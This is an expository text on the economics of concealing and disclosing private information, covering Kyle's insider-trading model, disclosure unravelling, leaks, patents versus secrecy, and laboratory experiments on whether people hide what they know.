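Someone who learns that a company is worth more than its share price implies can buy shares or announce the news. Economists have modeled both choices in detail, partly because a market makes the dealers' beliefs visible. If dealers compete to set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, a change in the price measures, in dollars, how much of the secret has leaked.

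### Hiding among other people's orders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model of the trader's choice, in which an insider knows what a share will be worth at the end of the day. Other people trade for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash, and their orders add up to a random number. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every trade, see only the total of all orders and set the price from it. Competition leaves them no profit on average.

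Aumann and Maschler's informed player had to randomise to hide what he knew. Kyle's insider has other people's orders to hide in.

Take a single round of trading. The gap between the share's true value and its current price follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10. The random orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Suppose that the market makers raise the price by k dollars for each share in the total order. This k is the *price impact*. An insider who knows that the gap is d and buys x shares expects to pay kx above the current price, so his expected profit is

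(d − kx) × x.

This is highest when x = d/(2k). He therefore buys just enough to push the price halfway to the true value, on average.

The market makers know that he buys 1/(2k) shares for each dollar of the gap, and k has to make the price equal to their best estimate. With normal distributions, that estimate is the total order multiplied by the covariance between the gap and the order, divided by the variance of the order. If V is the standard deviation of the gap and U that of the random orders, then

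k = [ V²/(2k) ] / [ V²/(4k²) + U² ], which gives k = V/(2U).

Here k is 10/2,000, or half a cent a share. An insider who knows that the share is worth $10 more than its price buys 1,000 shares, raises the price by $5 and expects to make $5,000. That is also the profit he can expect before he learns the secret, because his profit is proportional to the square of the gap between value and price, and the average square is 100.

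His orders vary as much as the random ones, so half of the variance in the total comes from his secret. Seeing the total therefore halves the variance of the market makers' estimate and cuts its standard deviation from $10 to about $7.

His profit that day depends on what other people happen to trade. If they sell 1,000 shares, the orders total zero, the price doesn't move and he makes $10,000. If they buy 1,000, the price jumps the full $10 and he makes nothing.

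More random trading hides the insider's orders better. If it doubles, the price impact of each share traded halves, and he buys twice as much and earns twice as much. The price ends up just as informative as before, and his profit comes entirely from the random traders' losses.

He gains nothing by adding random trades of his own. Buying 500 shares too many or 500 too few would cut his expected profit from $5,000 to $3,750, and the market makers, who see only the total, would not change their pricing rule.

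### Spreading the trades over a day

With more than one round, an order that earns money now also warns the market makers before the next round. Suppose the same random orders arrive in two equal batches, with trading after each. Under Kyle's equations, the insider with a $10 gap buys about 470 shares in the first round, compared with about 770 if he ignored the second. Holding back keeps more of his secret for later and raises his expected profit for the day to about $6,200. After both rounds, 35% of the original uncertainty remains.

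As the rounds become more frequent, the model approaches continuous trading and its solution becomes simpler. Price impact is constant at V/U, or one cent a share, which is twice the one-round figure. Uncertainty falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at the close. The insider expects to make $10,000, double his profit from a single round.

On average he still buys 1,000 shares, now at an even pace, and the price climbs by $10. He pays a price about halfway up the climb, which earns him $5,000. He earns the other $5,000 by buying more when random orders push the price down and buying less or selling when they push it up. Even an insider who knows that the opening price is right expects to make $5,000 this way, because he alone knows that each price movement is a mistake.

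The price impact has to stay constant for the trader to be willing to spread his trades out. If it were going to fall in the afternoon, he could buy heavily in the morning, drive the price up, and sell everything later while barely pushing the price down, for an unlimited profit. If it were going to rise, he would trade on his whole secret before it did.

Unlike the informed player in Hide, who revealed nothing for as long as he could, Kyle's insider reveals everything. His secret becomes public at the close, so any part he hasn't used by then is worthless.

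Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which an insider learns something new about a company's growth every period. The more often he can trade, the faster he reveals what he knows. His price impact is the same whether he trades quickly or slowly, so even slight impatience leads him to trade quickly.

Other changes to the market can lead the insider to randomise or hide his information again. When market makers see individual orders instead of the total, he randomises between trading and waiting, and sometimes trades against his own information. Laffont and Maskin (1990), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Insider Trading on the Stock Market*, argue that a large trader will typically prefer a price that reveals nothing about what he knows, as long as the asset's return isn't too variable.

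### Rival insiders

An insider gains from being patient only if nobody else knows the secret. In one round with two insiders who both know that the share is worth $10 more, each buys about 707 shares. Together they buy 1,414, which moves the price by $6.67 and leaves a third of the uncertainty, compared with half when there is one insider. Their combined profit is only slightly lower than a single insider's, at about $4,700, but they split it equally.

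The effect is far stronger over many rounds of trading. An insider who holds back early leaves the profit to his rival, so both trade hard at once. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that traders who know the same secret reveal most of it very rapidly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, they reveal all of it immediately. According to Vives, insiders who dislike risk reveal it even sooner because they want to trade before the price can move against them.

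Insiders race less to trade when they have different information. In Foster and Viswanathan's model, each insider has his own imprecise estimate of the share's value. The less these estimates have in common, the less the price reveals. Each insider can learn from the total order faster than the market makers can, since he knows his own part of it. His rivals therefore learn more from an aggressive trade than the market makers do, and towards the end each insider waits for the others to reveal information. In a continuous-time version by Back, Cao and Willard, after some point in the day the price is less accurate than it would be with a single insider.

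### Insiders who must report their trades

In the United States, company executives, directors and large shareholders have to report their trades in the company's shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission shortened the deadline from ten days to two business days in August 2002.

Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, added such reports to Kyle's model, so that each trade becomes public before the next round. Kyle's strategy then fails because the size of the first order would reveal the secret exactly. The market makers, with no uncertainty left, would trade any quantity at the price that order implied, so an insider could make an unlimited profit by placing a misleading first order.

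To avoid this, the insider adds a random number of shares to every order except the last. In the example with two rounds and a $10 gap, he buys 500 shares in the first round, plus or minus a random number with a standard deviation of 500. The price impact is half a cent a share in both rounds. Once the report comes out, the market makers change their estimate by one cent for each share he traded, in the direction of the trade. His expected profits then depend on the first order as follows:

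| First order | Profit on the first order | Expected profit in the second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 500 | −$6,250 | $11,250 | $5,000 |
| Doesn't trade | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Buys 500 | $3,750 | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Buys 1,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

Every first order gives the trader the same total expected profit, so he is willing to choose it partly at random. About one time in six he sells shares that he knows are too cheap. With ten rounds, chance accounts for nine tenths of the variance in his first order and half the variance in his ninth. In the tenth round he has no future profit to protect, so he trades only on what he knows.

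His expected profit is $5,000 however many rounds there are, the same as in Kyle's single round. Reporting therefore removes all he could have gained by spreading out his trades. With very frequent trading, reporting halves his profit and the price impact, and therefore the random traders' losses.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making*, extend the result to markets with only a few competing market makers. With three market makers, reporting cuts the insider's profit in the example from $10,000 to about $2,900 and the price impact from 2 cents to 0.87 cents. They also compared share trading before and after the 2002 rule. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for shares with fewer market makers relative to the rest, but the average gap was 2.5% of the share price in both periods.

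### When silence counts as bad news

An insider who has finished buying no longer needs to keep the secret. He now wants the price to reach the true value quickly, and announcing the secret does that. Other holders of secrets have no shares to buy and can only choose whether to speak.

Suppose that announcing a secret is free and that the audience can check the announcement, so the holder can stay silent but can't lie. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses student grades to show why an arrangement in which only holders of good news speak would break down. In the example, grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and employers judge a silent student by the average of everyone who is silent.

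1. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers take a silent student to have 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by speaking.
2. Once they speak, employers take a silent student to have 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 speaks.
3. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from speaking.

The argument, known as *unravelling*, works for any spread of grades. The best student in a silent group is always above the group's average, so he wants to leave the group by revealing his grade. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. In pure conflict the informed player could always guarantee himself u(p) by ignoring his secret, but here students can't protect themselves by keeping quiet.

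Unravelling requires everyone to agree about what counts as good news. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), a holder who doesn't know what the audience would prefer to hear may find it safer to keep quiet. Unravelling also requires the audience to be properly sceptical of silence, an assumption that a later section tests against laboratory experiments.

### The cost of informing rivals

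Robert Verrecchia proposed in 1983 that companies keep much of their information private because announcing it to investors also informs competitors. He modeled the harm as a fixed cost of announcing the company's value, the same whether that value is high or low.

Suppose that companies' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cost is 0.1. If every company below some threshold T stays silent, investors price a silent company at the average, T/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so

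T − 0.1 = T/2, which gives T = 0.2.

Companies worth more than 0.2 announce, and the rest stay silent and sell for 0.1. Unravelling still happens, but stops once the gain from leaving the silent group no longer covers the cost of announcing. At a cost of 0.25, half of the companies stay silent, and at 0.5 none announce.

In this example, four companies in five pay the cost of disclosure, but the average price is 0.5 whether or not any company discloses, because investors are right on average. The companies therefore lose 0.08 each on average and would be better off if they could all commit to staying silent. Such a promise would not hold, because a company with a high value always gains by breaking it.

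Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises two of Verrecchia's results. The threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing, and it falls as the company's information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the company more harm.

Smith notes a common criticism, that the real cost should depend on what the company reveals. Rivals may expand or cut back, depending on the news. If a company has found a cheaper way to make its product, rivals who learn of it will expect to sell less and will cut their output. The company then has good reason to tell both investors and rivals, and unravelling returns. If it has found that customers want more of a product that everyone in the industry makes, rivals who learn of it will expand, so the company has a reason to keep quiet.

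The same reasoning applies to companies that might enter the market. Smith describes a model by Darrough and Stoughton in which a company with good news wants to raise its share price but also to keep a competitor out. If entry is cheap or the market's prospects already look good, the competitor will probably enter anyway, so the company announces the news. If entry is expensive or the prospects look poor, the news might persuade the competitor to enter, so the company may stay silent.

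However, harm from rivals doesn't guarantee silence. *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage* (Matsuno, 2024) reviews models that include the rival explicitly and finds that several always have an equilibrium in which everyone announces everything.

Matsuno's model rules out full disclosure. Only the leading company knows how strong demand will be, and it can't prove this to anyone. It decides how much to produce and whether to announce the plan before a competitor chooses its own output. If the leader announces a large plan, the competitor leaves it more of the market. But the announcement also reveals that demand is strong, which encourages the competitor to produce more. To avoid signaling strong demand, the leader would have to announce less than it would like to make.

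When demand is weak, the leader announces its planned output, because otherwise the competitor would produce too much. When demand is strong, the leader conceals its plan and produces what it wants. Silence therefore means good news about demand in this model, whereas in Verrecchia's it means bad news. The more alike the two companies' products are, the less often the leader announces. Toyota regularly publishes its planned output for the coming year. BMW's 2021 report included the number of electrified vehicles it expected to deliver, but the company stopped publishing this forecast the next year. We can't tell from either case what the company knew about demand.

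A company may also hold a secret about its rival, such as what the rival's customers will pay. Bagnoli and Watts (2010), in *Knowing versus Telling Private Information about a Rival*, find that a company choosing its policy in advance should always disclose such facts. In their model, the rival doesn't know the facts until the company discloses them. The rival then raises or lowers its output depending on the facts, and the company, knowing them too, can adjust its own output each time. The company's profit is the square of the quantity it sells, so it earns more when that quantity varies around the same average. Selling 3 units half the time and 5 the other half brings an average profit of 17, compared with 16 from always selling 4.

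### A holder who may know nothing

In 1985, Ronald Dye proposed another explanation for silence, which is that the audience may not be sure the holder has a secret. A drug company that says nothing about a trial may have bad results or no results yet, and a company with no results cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose again that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a fifth of managers know nothing about their company's value. Investors then pay 0.31 for a silent company, and managers who know that theirs is worth less than this keep quiet. Of all companies, 20% are silent because their managers know nothing, and these are worth 0.5 on average. About another 25% are silent because their managers are hiding values, which average 0.155. Together the silent companies are worth 0.31 on average, so a manager whose company is worth exactly 0.31 gets the same price by disclosing as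 by staying silent.

Even a small chance that a manager knows nothing lets many informed managers hide bad news. If 5% of managers know nothing, informed managers hide any value below 0.18, and if 1% know nothing, they hide any value below 0.09. The threshold is always below the average value, because a manager with average news who stayed silent would be grouped with managers hiding worse news and valued below average.

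Smith considers this model a good fit for drug trials, whose results arrive at unpredictable times. It fits earnings forecasts less well, since a manager almost always knows something about earnings. Neither Dye's model nor Verrecchia's easily explains why managers often volunteer bad news. Managers may do so to earn a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits, motives that neither model includes.

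### Secrets that may leak anyway

If a manager stays silent, the secret may still leak. *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, shows that whether this risk encourages him to announce it first depends on what leaks.

They add a chance of a leak to Dye's model. Some leaks reveal the company's value. Others reveal only that the manager knows something, as when a photograph of an unreleased phone gets out but nobody can tell what it means for profits. In the example where 80% of managers are informed, their equations give these thresholds, below which an informed manager stays silent:

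| Chance of a leak if he stays silent | Leak reveals the value | Leak reveals only that he knows something |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A leak that reveals the value does not harm a manager at the threshold, because he gets the same price as if he had announced it. But when no leak appears, investors think it more likely that he had nothing to hide, so they pay a higher price if he stays silent. The risk of such leaks therefore makes managers disclose less.

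A leak that reveals only that the manager knows something is much more damaging. Investors conclude that he was hiding bad news, and they price the company at the average of all values below the threshold. If the chance of such a leak is 50%, they price a silent company at 0.375 without a leak and 0.125 after one. Silence therefore brings an average price of 0.25, so a manager whose company is worth 0.3 would rather announce its value.

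Real leaks may be of either kind. If nine in ten leaks reveal the value, the threshold rises with the chance of a leak until that chance reaches 72%, and then falls.

The threat also depends on the manager's patience. If he cares mainly about the price later, he can wait to see whether a leak appears and then correct the bad impression. Early in 2020, leaks suggested that Apple's next iPhone would be late. Apple said nothing, and investors feared a delay of months. In July its chief financial officer announced that the delay would be a few weeks.

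### Selling and protecting an invention

A company can announce its value without losing anything, but an inventor's secret is harder to announce because it is what he has to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until he knows it, and by then he has no reason to pay for it.

In a 1994 paper, James Anton and Dennis Yao showed that an inventor without a patent can sometimes escape this problem by revealing the idea first and still get paid. Suppose an idea would earn a company $10 million if it alone used it, but only $3 million if a competitor used it too. The inventor shows the idea to one company, which now has it for nothing. But he can still show it to the competitor, which would cost the first company $7 million, so that company has good reason to offer him a share of the profits for as long as nobody else has the idea.

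This works only if there is a competitor to tell and the threat to tell it is believable. In a later paper, Anton and Yao considered an inventor who reveals part of the idea as evidence of its quality and sells the rest. An inventor with a poor idea has nothing impressive to show, so a buyer who sees something good can reasonably pay for what remains. As with the partially revealing strategies of repeated games, the inventor has to judge how much is enough to change the buyer's belief, because he can't charge for what he reveals.

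A patent offers legal protection, but the inventor must publish how the invention works, and courts don't always stop or punish copying. Anton and Yao's *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004) examines this tradeoff for a company that has found a way to lower its production costs. The company wants its rival to know this, because a rival that expects tough competition will produce less. But the evidence that would convince the rival would also help it copy the method.

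When legal protection is weak, the company's best policy depends on the size of the invention:

- It patents a small invention and publishes it in full. Copying would gain the rival too little to be worth the risk of a lawsuit.
- It patents a medium-sized one but publishes only part of what it knows. The rival copies that part and expects to pay some damages, which act as a kind of licence fee.
- It protects a large one mainly by secrecy. The rival would gain so much by copying that the likely damages wouldn't deter it or make up for the company's loss.

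A company that publishes little may therefore have the most to hide, so its rival can't treat a lack of patents as a sign of weakness. US securities rules reduce this doubt a little because, as Smith notes, they require companies to disclose that they possess secret technologies, but not how those technologies work. Investors and rivals can then learn that a secret exists, and researchers can compare what companies patent with what they keep back, as a later section describes.

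## Laboratory experiments: do people hide what they know?

The theories described so far describe people who choose at random even when a sure gain is available, save a secret for the right occasion, and draw the right conclusion from another person's silence. Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether people do these things, because the experimenter can calculate what the best play would earn. Outside the laboratory, it is often impossible to tell whether a trader who revealed what he knew made a mistake or had little to lose.

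### Three games in Strasbourg

In June 2007 Jacquemet and Koessler had about 160 people at the University of Strasbourg play Reveal, Hide and Split, the three games from the section on repeated games. Each session used only one of the three. Each pair stayed together in the same roles for 20 games, four of each length from one to five rounds. As in the model, the opponent saw every move but learned her score only when a game ended. Each player earned one euro per point of their average score in three randomly chosen games.

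A control group played Hide with neither player knowing the table. The player in the informed role made the matching move (Top if the table was A, Bottom if it was B) between 43% and 57% of the time, depending on the round, so real ignorance in this game produces a rate of about half.

These are the average points per round for the player in the informed role:

| Game | 1 round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
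| Reveal, predicted | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Reveal, measured | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 |
| Split, predicted | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Split, measured | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Hide, predicted | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Hide, measured | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Hide with nobody informed, predicted | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
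| Hide with nobody informed, measured | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |

In Reveal, the best plan is to use the secret in every round, and people did so 94% to 100% of the time.

In Split, the best long-run plan is to choose the matching move with probability 3/4 in the first round and then repeat whichever move was chosen. In games of three or more rounds, players made the matching move between 66% and 89% of the time before the last round, which is close to 3/4 on average. But they don't seem to have kept repeating their first move. Jacquemet and Koessler's counts imply that players who had made two or more moves in a game had stuck to a single move only 64% of the time. If they had chosen afresh in every round, with a 3/4 chance of the matching move, the figure would have been about 51%. Choosing afresh gradually gives the secret away, but opponents didn't take full advantage. In the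 last round, more than a third of them still played Right, a column they should have abandoned by then.

### Leaking in Hide

Hide was the hard one. This table compares how often informed players should have made the matching move, according to the strategies in Jacquemet and Koessler's appendix, with how often they did:

| Length of game | Best plan, round by round | Observed, round by round |
|---|---|---|
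| 2 rounds | 50%, 100% | 89%, 98% |
| 3 rounds | 50%, 50%, 100% | 79%, 87%, 95% |
| 4 rounds | 57%, 57%, 57%, 100% | 73%, 73%, 89%, 98% |
| 5 rounds | 50%, 57%, 57%, 57%, 100% | 58%, 71%, 74%, 85%, 98% |

Players leaked too much in every round but the last, though they leaked less when more rounds remained. With one round left after the current one, they made the matching move 85% to 89% of the time, whatever the length of the game. The rate was 73% to 79% with two rounds left, 71% to 73% with three, and 58% with four. Players seem to have understood that an early leak does more damage than a late one, but to have underestimated the damage.

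The loss is clearest in the two-round game. Against an opponent who reads the first move perfectly, a player who makes the matching move 89% of the time averages 2.8 points a round, compared with 3.75 for one who chooses the first move by coin toss. The players averaged 3.14, a shortfall of 0.6 points that is hard to attribute to chance. The 0.4-point shortfall in the five-round game is borderline.

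In Hide, informed players averaged more than the control group at every game length, and Jacquemet and Koessler conclude in their working paper that the value of the secret is never negative. They had wondered whether knowing the secret might hurt players in the longer games, since a player who can't stop making the matching move would do better not to know the table.

That conclusion needs some care in the five-round game. Informed players averaged 2.65, against 2.10 in the control group. But two people who know nothing should average 2.5, and the difference between 2.65 and 2.5 could easily be chance. With 33 pairs, the true average could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.1. The players also benefited from their opponents' mistakes. Someone who chose at random, independently in each round, and made the matching move at the observed five-round rates would average only about 2.3 against an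 opponent who drew every correct inference, which is less than he would get by ignoring the secret.

The real opponents played well but not perfectly. When an informed player had made only matching moves so far, his opponent lost her 10 points in just 15% of the rounds that followed. Her average score was 4.0 after mostly misleading moves and 7.8 after mostly matching ones.

The 2011 working paper reports that the measured value of the secret matches the prediction in most instances, while the article that Jacquemet and Koessler published in 2013 says only that it doesn't always match. Both report that having the secret never hurt, that its value fell as games got longer, and that this value stayed between its theoretical values for a single round and for an endless game. A summary of the article from the Paris School of Economics, where Jacquemet and Koessler worked, adds that imperfect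 hiding made little difference in the end because players hid more when they had more to lose from leaks.

Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, had earlier used a two-round game equivalent to Hide. According to Jacquemet and Koessler, his informed players also used the secret too much and earned less than they should have. To study how people learn such games, Feltovich compared equilibrium play with two models of learning, one in which people repeat whatever has paid off and one in which they respond to what opponents have done before. Both learning models fitted the data better than equilibrium on almost every criterion. They also predict that play will circle around the equilibrium much more than it moves towards it, so practice alone may not teach people to hide.

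### Spies who can't resist

Hide requires players to work out a fairly complicated random strategy, so the leaks may have happened because the arithmetic was too hard. Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, studied a simpler game, the two-round hide-and-seek that Wang later extended. The hider knows in advance the probability that the seeker is a spy who can see where she is. After the first round, the hider decides whether to play the second.

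In Wang's summary of the equilibrium, a spy should use his knowledge at once if the stakes in the first round are large. If they are small, he should imitate an ordinary seeker and save his knowledge for the second round. The reason can be illustrated with invented numbers, using the earlier example in which there are four hiding places and the hider tolerates up to a 1/3 chance of being found. If one seeker in ten is a spy and she has no further evidence, her chance of being found in the second round is 0.325, just below her limit, so she would stay.

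Now suppose that spies always find her in the first round. Ordinary seekers find her a quarter of the time, so being found raises the probability that she is facing a spy from 10% to 31%. If she stays, her chance of being found again is 48%, so she should leave. A seeker who fails to find her cannot be a spy, so she stays.

If finding her is worth 3 points to the seeker in the first round and 2 in the second, a spy should find her in the first round. If it is worth 1 point in the first round and 2 in the second, he would rather miss her at first and get 2 later. But he can't always miss her, because if spies never found her in the first round, being found would prove that the seeker was guessing. She would then stay, and a spy could find her twice. In equilibrium, a spy finds her in the first round 28% of the time, barely more often than an ordinary seeker would, and she leaves half the times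 she is found.

In Lee's laboratory, a substantial share of the spies failed to feign ignorance when they should have, and they earned less than they could have. The hiders judged accurately what spies were doing and mostly responded as well as they could, so spies who gave themselves away usually earned less. More surprisingly, spies made this mistake even though they largely predicted how suspicious the hiders would be. Some people feigned ignorance much more readily than others, and players improved only moderately with practice.

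A holder can also try to plant a false belief. Vega-Redondo and Yu, with several colleagues, had people play the Chinos game, a parlour game in which each player hides some coins in a fist and the players take turns guessing the total. A guess gives away something about the guesser's own coins. In one version the first player to guess correctly wins, and in equilibrium every guess reveals what the guesser holds. In the other version the last correct guesser wins, so early guessers should hide what they know. They instead distorted their guesses to mislead the players after them. This worked, although their gains shrank as the game went on.

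Hardly anybody in Strasbourg tried this, though it might have worked there too. In a two-round game of Hide, the informed player gains by misleading his opponent in the first round if she follows his move more than three quarters of the time. The 15% figure suggests that opponents followed it about 85% of the time. The gain wouldn't last against an opponent who noticed the habit, and players in a fixed pair would have had 20 games to notice it.

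### Pretending not to know

Neither experiment shows whether people could act ignorant if they tried. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, tested this directly with 1,001 adults recruited online. Half played Battleship, clicking on a grid of 25 squares to find three hidden ships. The others played Hangman, guessing the letters of a hidden word. Everyone played five normal games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen. For those five, participants were told to play as if the solution weren't there and were promised a bonus for games that looked like real ones.

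Pretenders matched many features of honest play:

- In Battleship they took 15.8 clicks on average to find the ships, compared with 16.1 in normal games.
- In Hangman they made 2.8 wrong guesses a game instead of 1.9, but they made more of them for the words that really were harder. Across words, the rank correlation between pretend and real difficulty was 0.97.
- Their wrong guesses were sensible ones, given what they were pretending to know.
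- They slowed down after a hit, as real players do, and took longest over decisions of middling uncertainty.

Pretenders also exaggerated how their speed changed with hits and misses. In normal games of Battleship, players clicked about 0.1 seconds faster when they hit a ship than when they missed, but in pretend games the difference was 0.3 seconds. The number of misses also varied much less between pretend games than between real ones, as though each pretender were acting out a typical game every time. About 4% of the Battleship players clicked through all the ships without an error, and Mazor and colleagues left them out of the later comparisons.

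The clearest failures came when the truth was surprising. Mazor and colleagues showed Hangman players a half-finished fruit, "_A_A_A". Of those who didn't know the answer, 90% guessed B or N next, presumably thinking of BANANA. So did 78% of those who knew the answer was BANANA, but only 29% of those who knew it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group avoided P, so they realised that PAPAYA should be hard to guess, but they couldn't work out that BANANA would have come to mind first. The same thing happened with the body parts HAND and HAIR. People whose secrets are surprising have the most to gain from hiding them, and may be the worst at imagining what they would have done without knowing them.

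Other people could not reliably tell who was pretending. After playing, participants watched replays of earlier games and tried to pick out the pretenders. They were right 51% of the time in both experiments, where guessing would give 50%, even though they had just played both kinds of game themselves. Participants who were better at pretending were not better at spotting it.

A simple statistical classifier did better, using only each player's typical decision time, the quality of their guesses and the number of guesses that made no sense. It picked the pretender from a pair 72% of the time in Battleship, and judged single players correctly 60% of the time in Hangman. These rates are modest, but if the classifier's errors were independent, a majority verdict over nine Battleship pairs would be right about 92% of the time. People who pretend well enough to fool a person watching a single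 game might therefore not fool an organisation that keeps records. The sign of pretending that Mazor and colleagues found, games too similar to one another, resembles the regular pattern of hits and misses that could give away the patient player in Wang's model.

### Reading silence

Experiments on open disclosure test a different skill. According to the unravelling argument, someone who can prove what he knows will disclose it unless it is the worst possible news.

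Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used a two-player game to test whether people hide what they know. A sender sees a secret whole number between 1 and 5 and either reports it truthfully or reports nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is. In equilibrium, the sender reports every number except possibly 1, and the receiver guesses 1 if the sender reports nothing.

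Senders almost always reported the highest numbers but often kept quiet about middling ones. This was the right choice, because receivers who heard nothing guessed too high, which made silence more profitable than the theory predicts. If, for example, the numbers 1 to 5 were equally likely and a receiver ignored what silence meant, she would guess 3 whenever she heard nothing. Senders holding a 1 or a 2 would then gain by staying quiet, and the numbers they hid would average 1.5, half her guess.

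Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their guesses fitted their stated beliefs, so their mistake was in what they believed about senders, not in how they acted on those beliefs. Most individuals came close to either taking silence at face value or seeing through it completely. Oddly, players from the same pool, and in some versions the very same people, kept quiet about low numbers as senders but didn't conclude as receivers that others were doing the same.

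Receivers improved when they learned the true number right after each guess over many rounds, and senders eventually moved towards disclosing all but the worst numbers. When the feedback came late or only as a group average, receivers improved much more slowly. When players also kept the same role throughout, their mistakes didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Few markets give such good feedback. Someone who buys a house rarely buys another soon afterwards, and a diner may never learn the hygiene rating that a restaurant didn't post.

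Silence can persist even when the audience is properly sceptical. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, replaced the audience with a formula. Six players in Düsseldorf took the part of workers with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, which all of them knew. A worker who disclosed earned his productivity minus a fee. Everyone who stayed silent earned the average productivity of the silent workers, so nobody could fool a gullible employer. With a fee of 100, the payoffs build a chain:

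| Worker's productivity | Pay if he discloses | Pay if he is silent, once everyone above him has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | 507 | 483 |
| 582 | 482 | 458 |
| 551 | 451 | 427 |
| 510 | 410 | 386 |
| 448 | 348 | 324 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 |

Each of the top five workers gains about 24 by disclosing, but only if everyone above him has disclosed. If the best worker stays silent, the next one would earn 482 by disclosing and 483 by staying silent. Each worker therefore has to trust everyone above him to reason correctly, which for the fifth worker means four people. With a fee of 28, the top three workers should disclose if nobody else does, and the next two should disclose once the top three have, so the reasoning takes only two steps.

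Benndorf and colleagues varied the fee, and also what the players could see. In some groups the workers decided without knowing what the others were doing. In others they had five minutes in which a screen showed everyone's current choice and the pay that each option would bring, and they could change their minds as often as they liked. These are the shares of the top five workers who disclosed:

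| Fee | Others' choices hidden | Others' choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 67% |
| 28 | 78% | 95% |

In every group, the top five workers should all have disclosed. This happened in none of the 11 groups with the high fee and hidden choices, but in 8 of 11 with the low fee and visible choices. Lowering the fee had a clear effect. Showing the choices had a weaker one, and with the high fee the increase from 55% to 67% could be chance. The weaker effect is less surprising given that, even when choices are visible, one confused worker near the top can stop the chain for everybody below him. With the high fee and hidden choices, the disclosure rate fell by about 19 percentage points with each step down the list, as expected if people differ in how many steps ahead they think.

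The middle workers often had good reason to stay silent because other people did. Jin and colleagues' senders were in the same position. In both experiments, a few people who reasoned badly made it worthwhile for others to keep their secrets.

### Small stakes and ready-made secrets

Some features of these experiments probably make people look worse at hiding information than they would be elsewhere. The stakes were tiny. Each of the 20 games in Strasbourg decided a twentieth of a player's expected winnings, so the average mistake in a two-round game of Hide cost a few cents. A trader who risks prison or a ruined career has more reason to think about his next move. The subjects were also mostly students or online volunteers who had never kept this sort of secret for a living, whereas poker players and intelligence officers who are bad at it may not last long in their jobs.

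The longest game had only five rounds, so the results may understate or overstate how well people would hide in longer games. In Hide, a leak does more harm the more rounds follow it, and players leaked least when they had the most rounds ahead. This suggests that they might hide quite well at the start of a long game. But they would also have to keep hiding for longer, and a player who slips in the tenth of a hundred rounds is exposed to the harm for the other ninety.

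The experiments also spared players several problems that real holders of secrets face. Every player knew that there was a secret, what it might be and how likely each possibility was. A real holder may not realise that his information is valuable, or may not know how much his opponent already suspects. But real opponents often don't know there is anything to look for. The judges who watched Mazor and colleagues' replays knew that about half the games were fakes, which should have made them much more suspicious than a normal observer, yet they couldn't tell which ones.

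### Temptation, miscalculation or inability

People might fail to hide a secret because they can't act ignorant, because they misjudge how much they will lose by revealing it, or because they can't resist an immediate gain.

Inability to feign ignorance explains little of what happened in Strasbourg. In Hide, a player can act ignorant by flipping a coin. Pretending in Battleship and Hangman is much harder, yet unpractised pretenders fooled everyone who watched them. Inability matters more when the secret is surprising, as with PAPAYA, or when the opponent can analyse a long record.

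Temptation in the ordinary sense, wanting money sooner, doesn't fit well either, because players in Strasbourg received all their winnings at the end of the session, whichever round they earned them in. They may instead have been tempted by the matching move because it is obviously the best one for the current round, and choosing the other feels like throwing points away. The best evidence for this kind of temptation comes from Lee's spies, who predicted the hiders' suspicion more or less correctly and still looked in the right place.

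Yet a person can predict suspicion and still not work out what it means for his own plan. This miscalculation explains the widest range of results. People revealed too much in Hide and too little in the disclosure games, so there is no general urge to talk or to keep quiet. In both cases they leaned towards the choice that would be best if nobody reacted to it. The matching move is best in a single round, and silence is best for most of the workers in Düsseldorf if everyone else is silent. The players who leaked less when more rounds remained were evidently taking some account of the future, but not enough.

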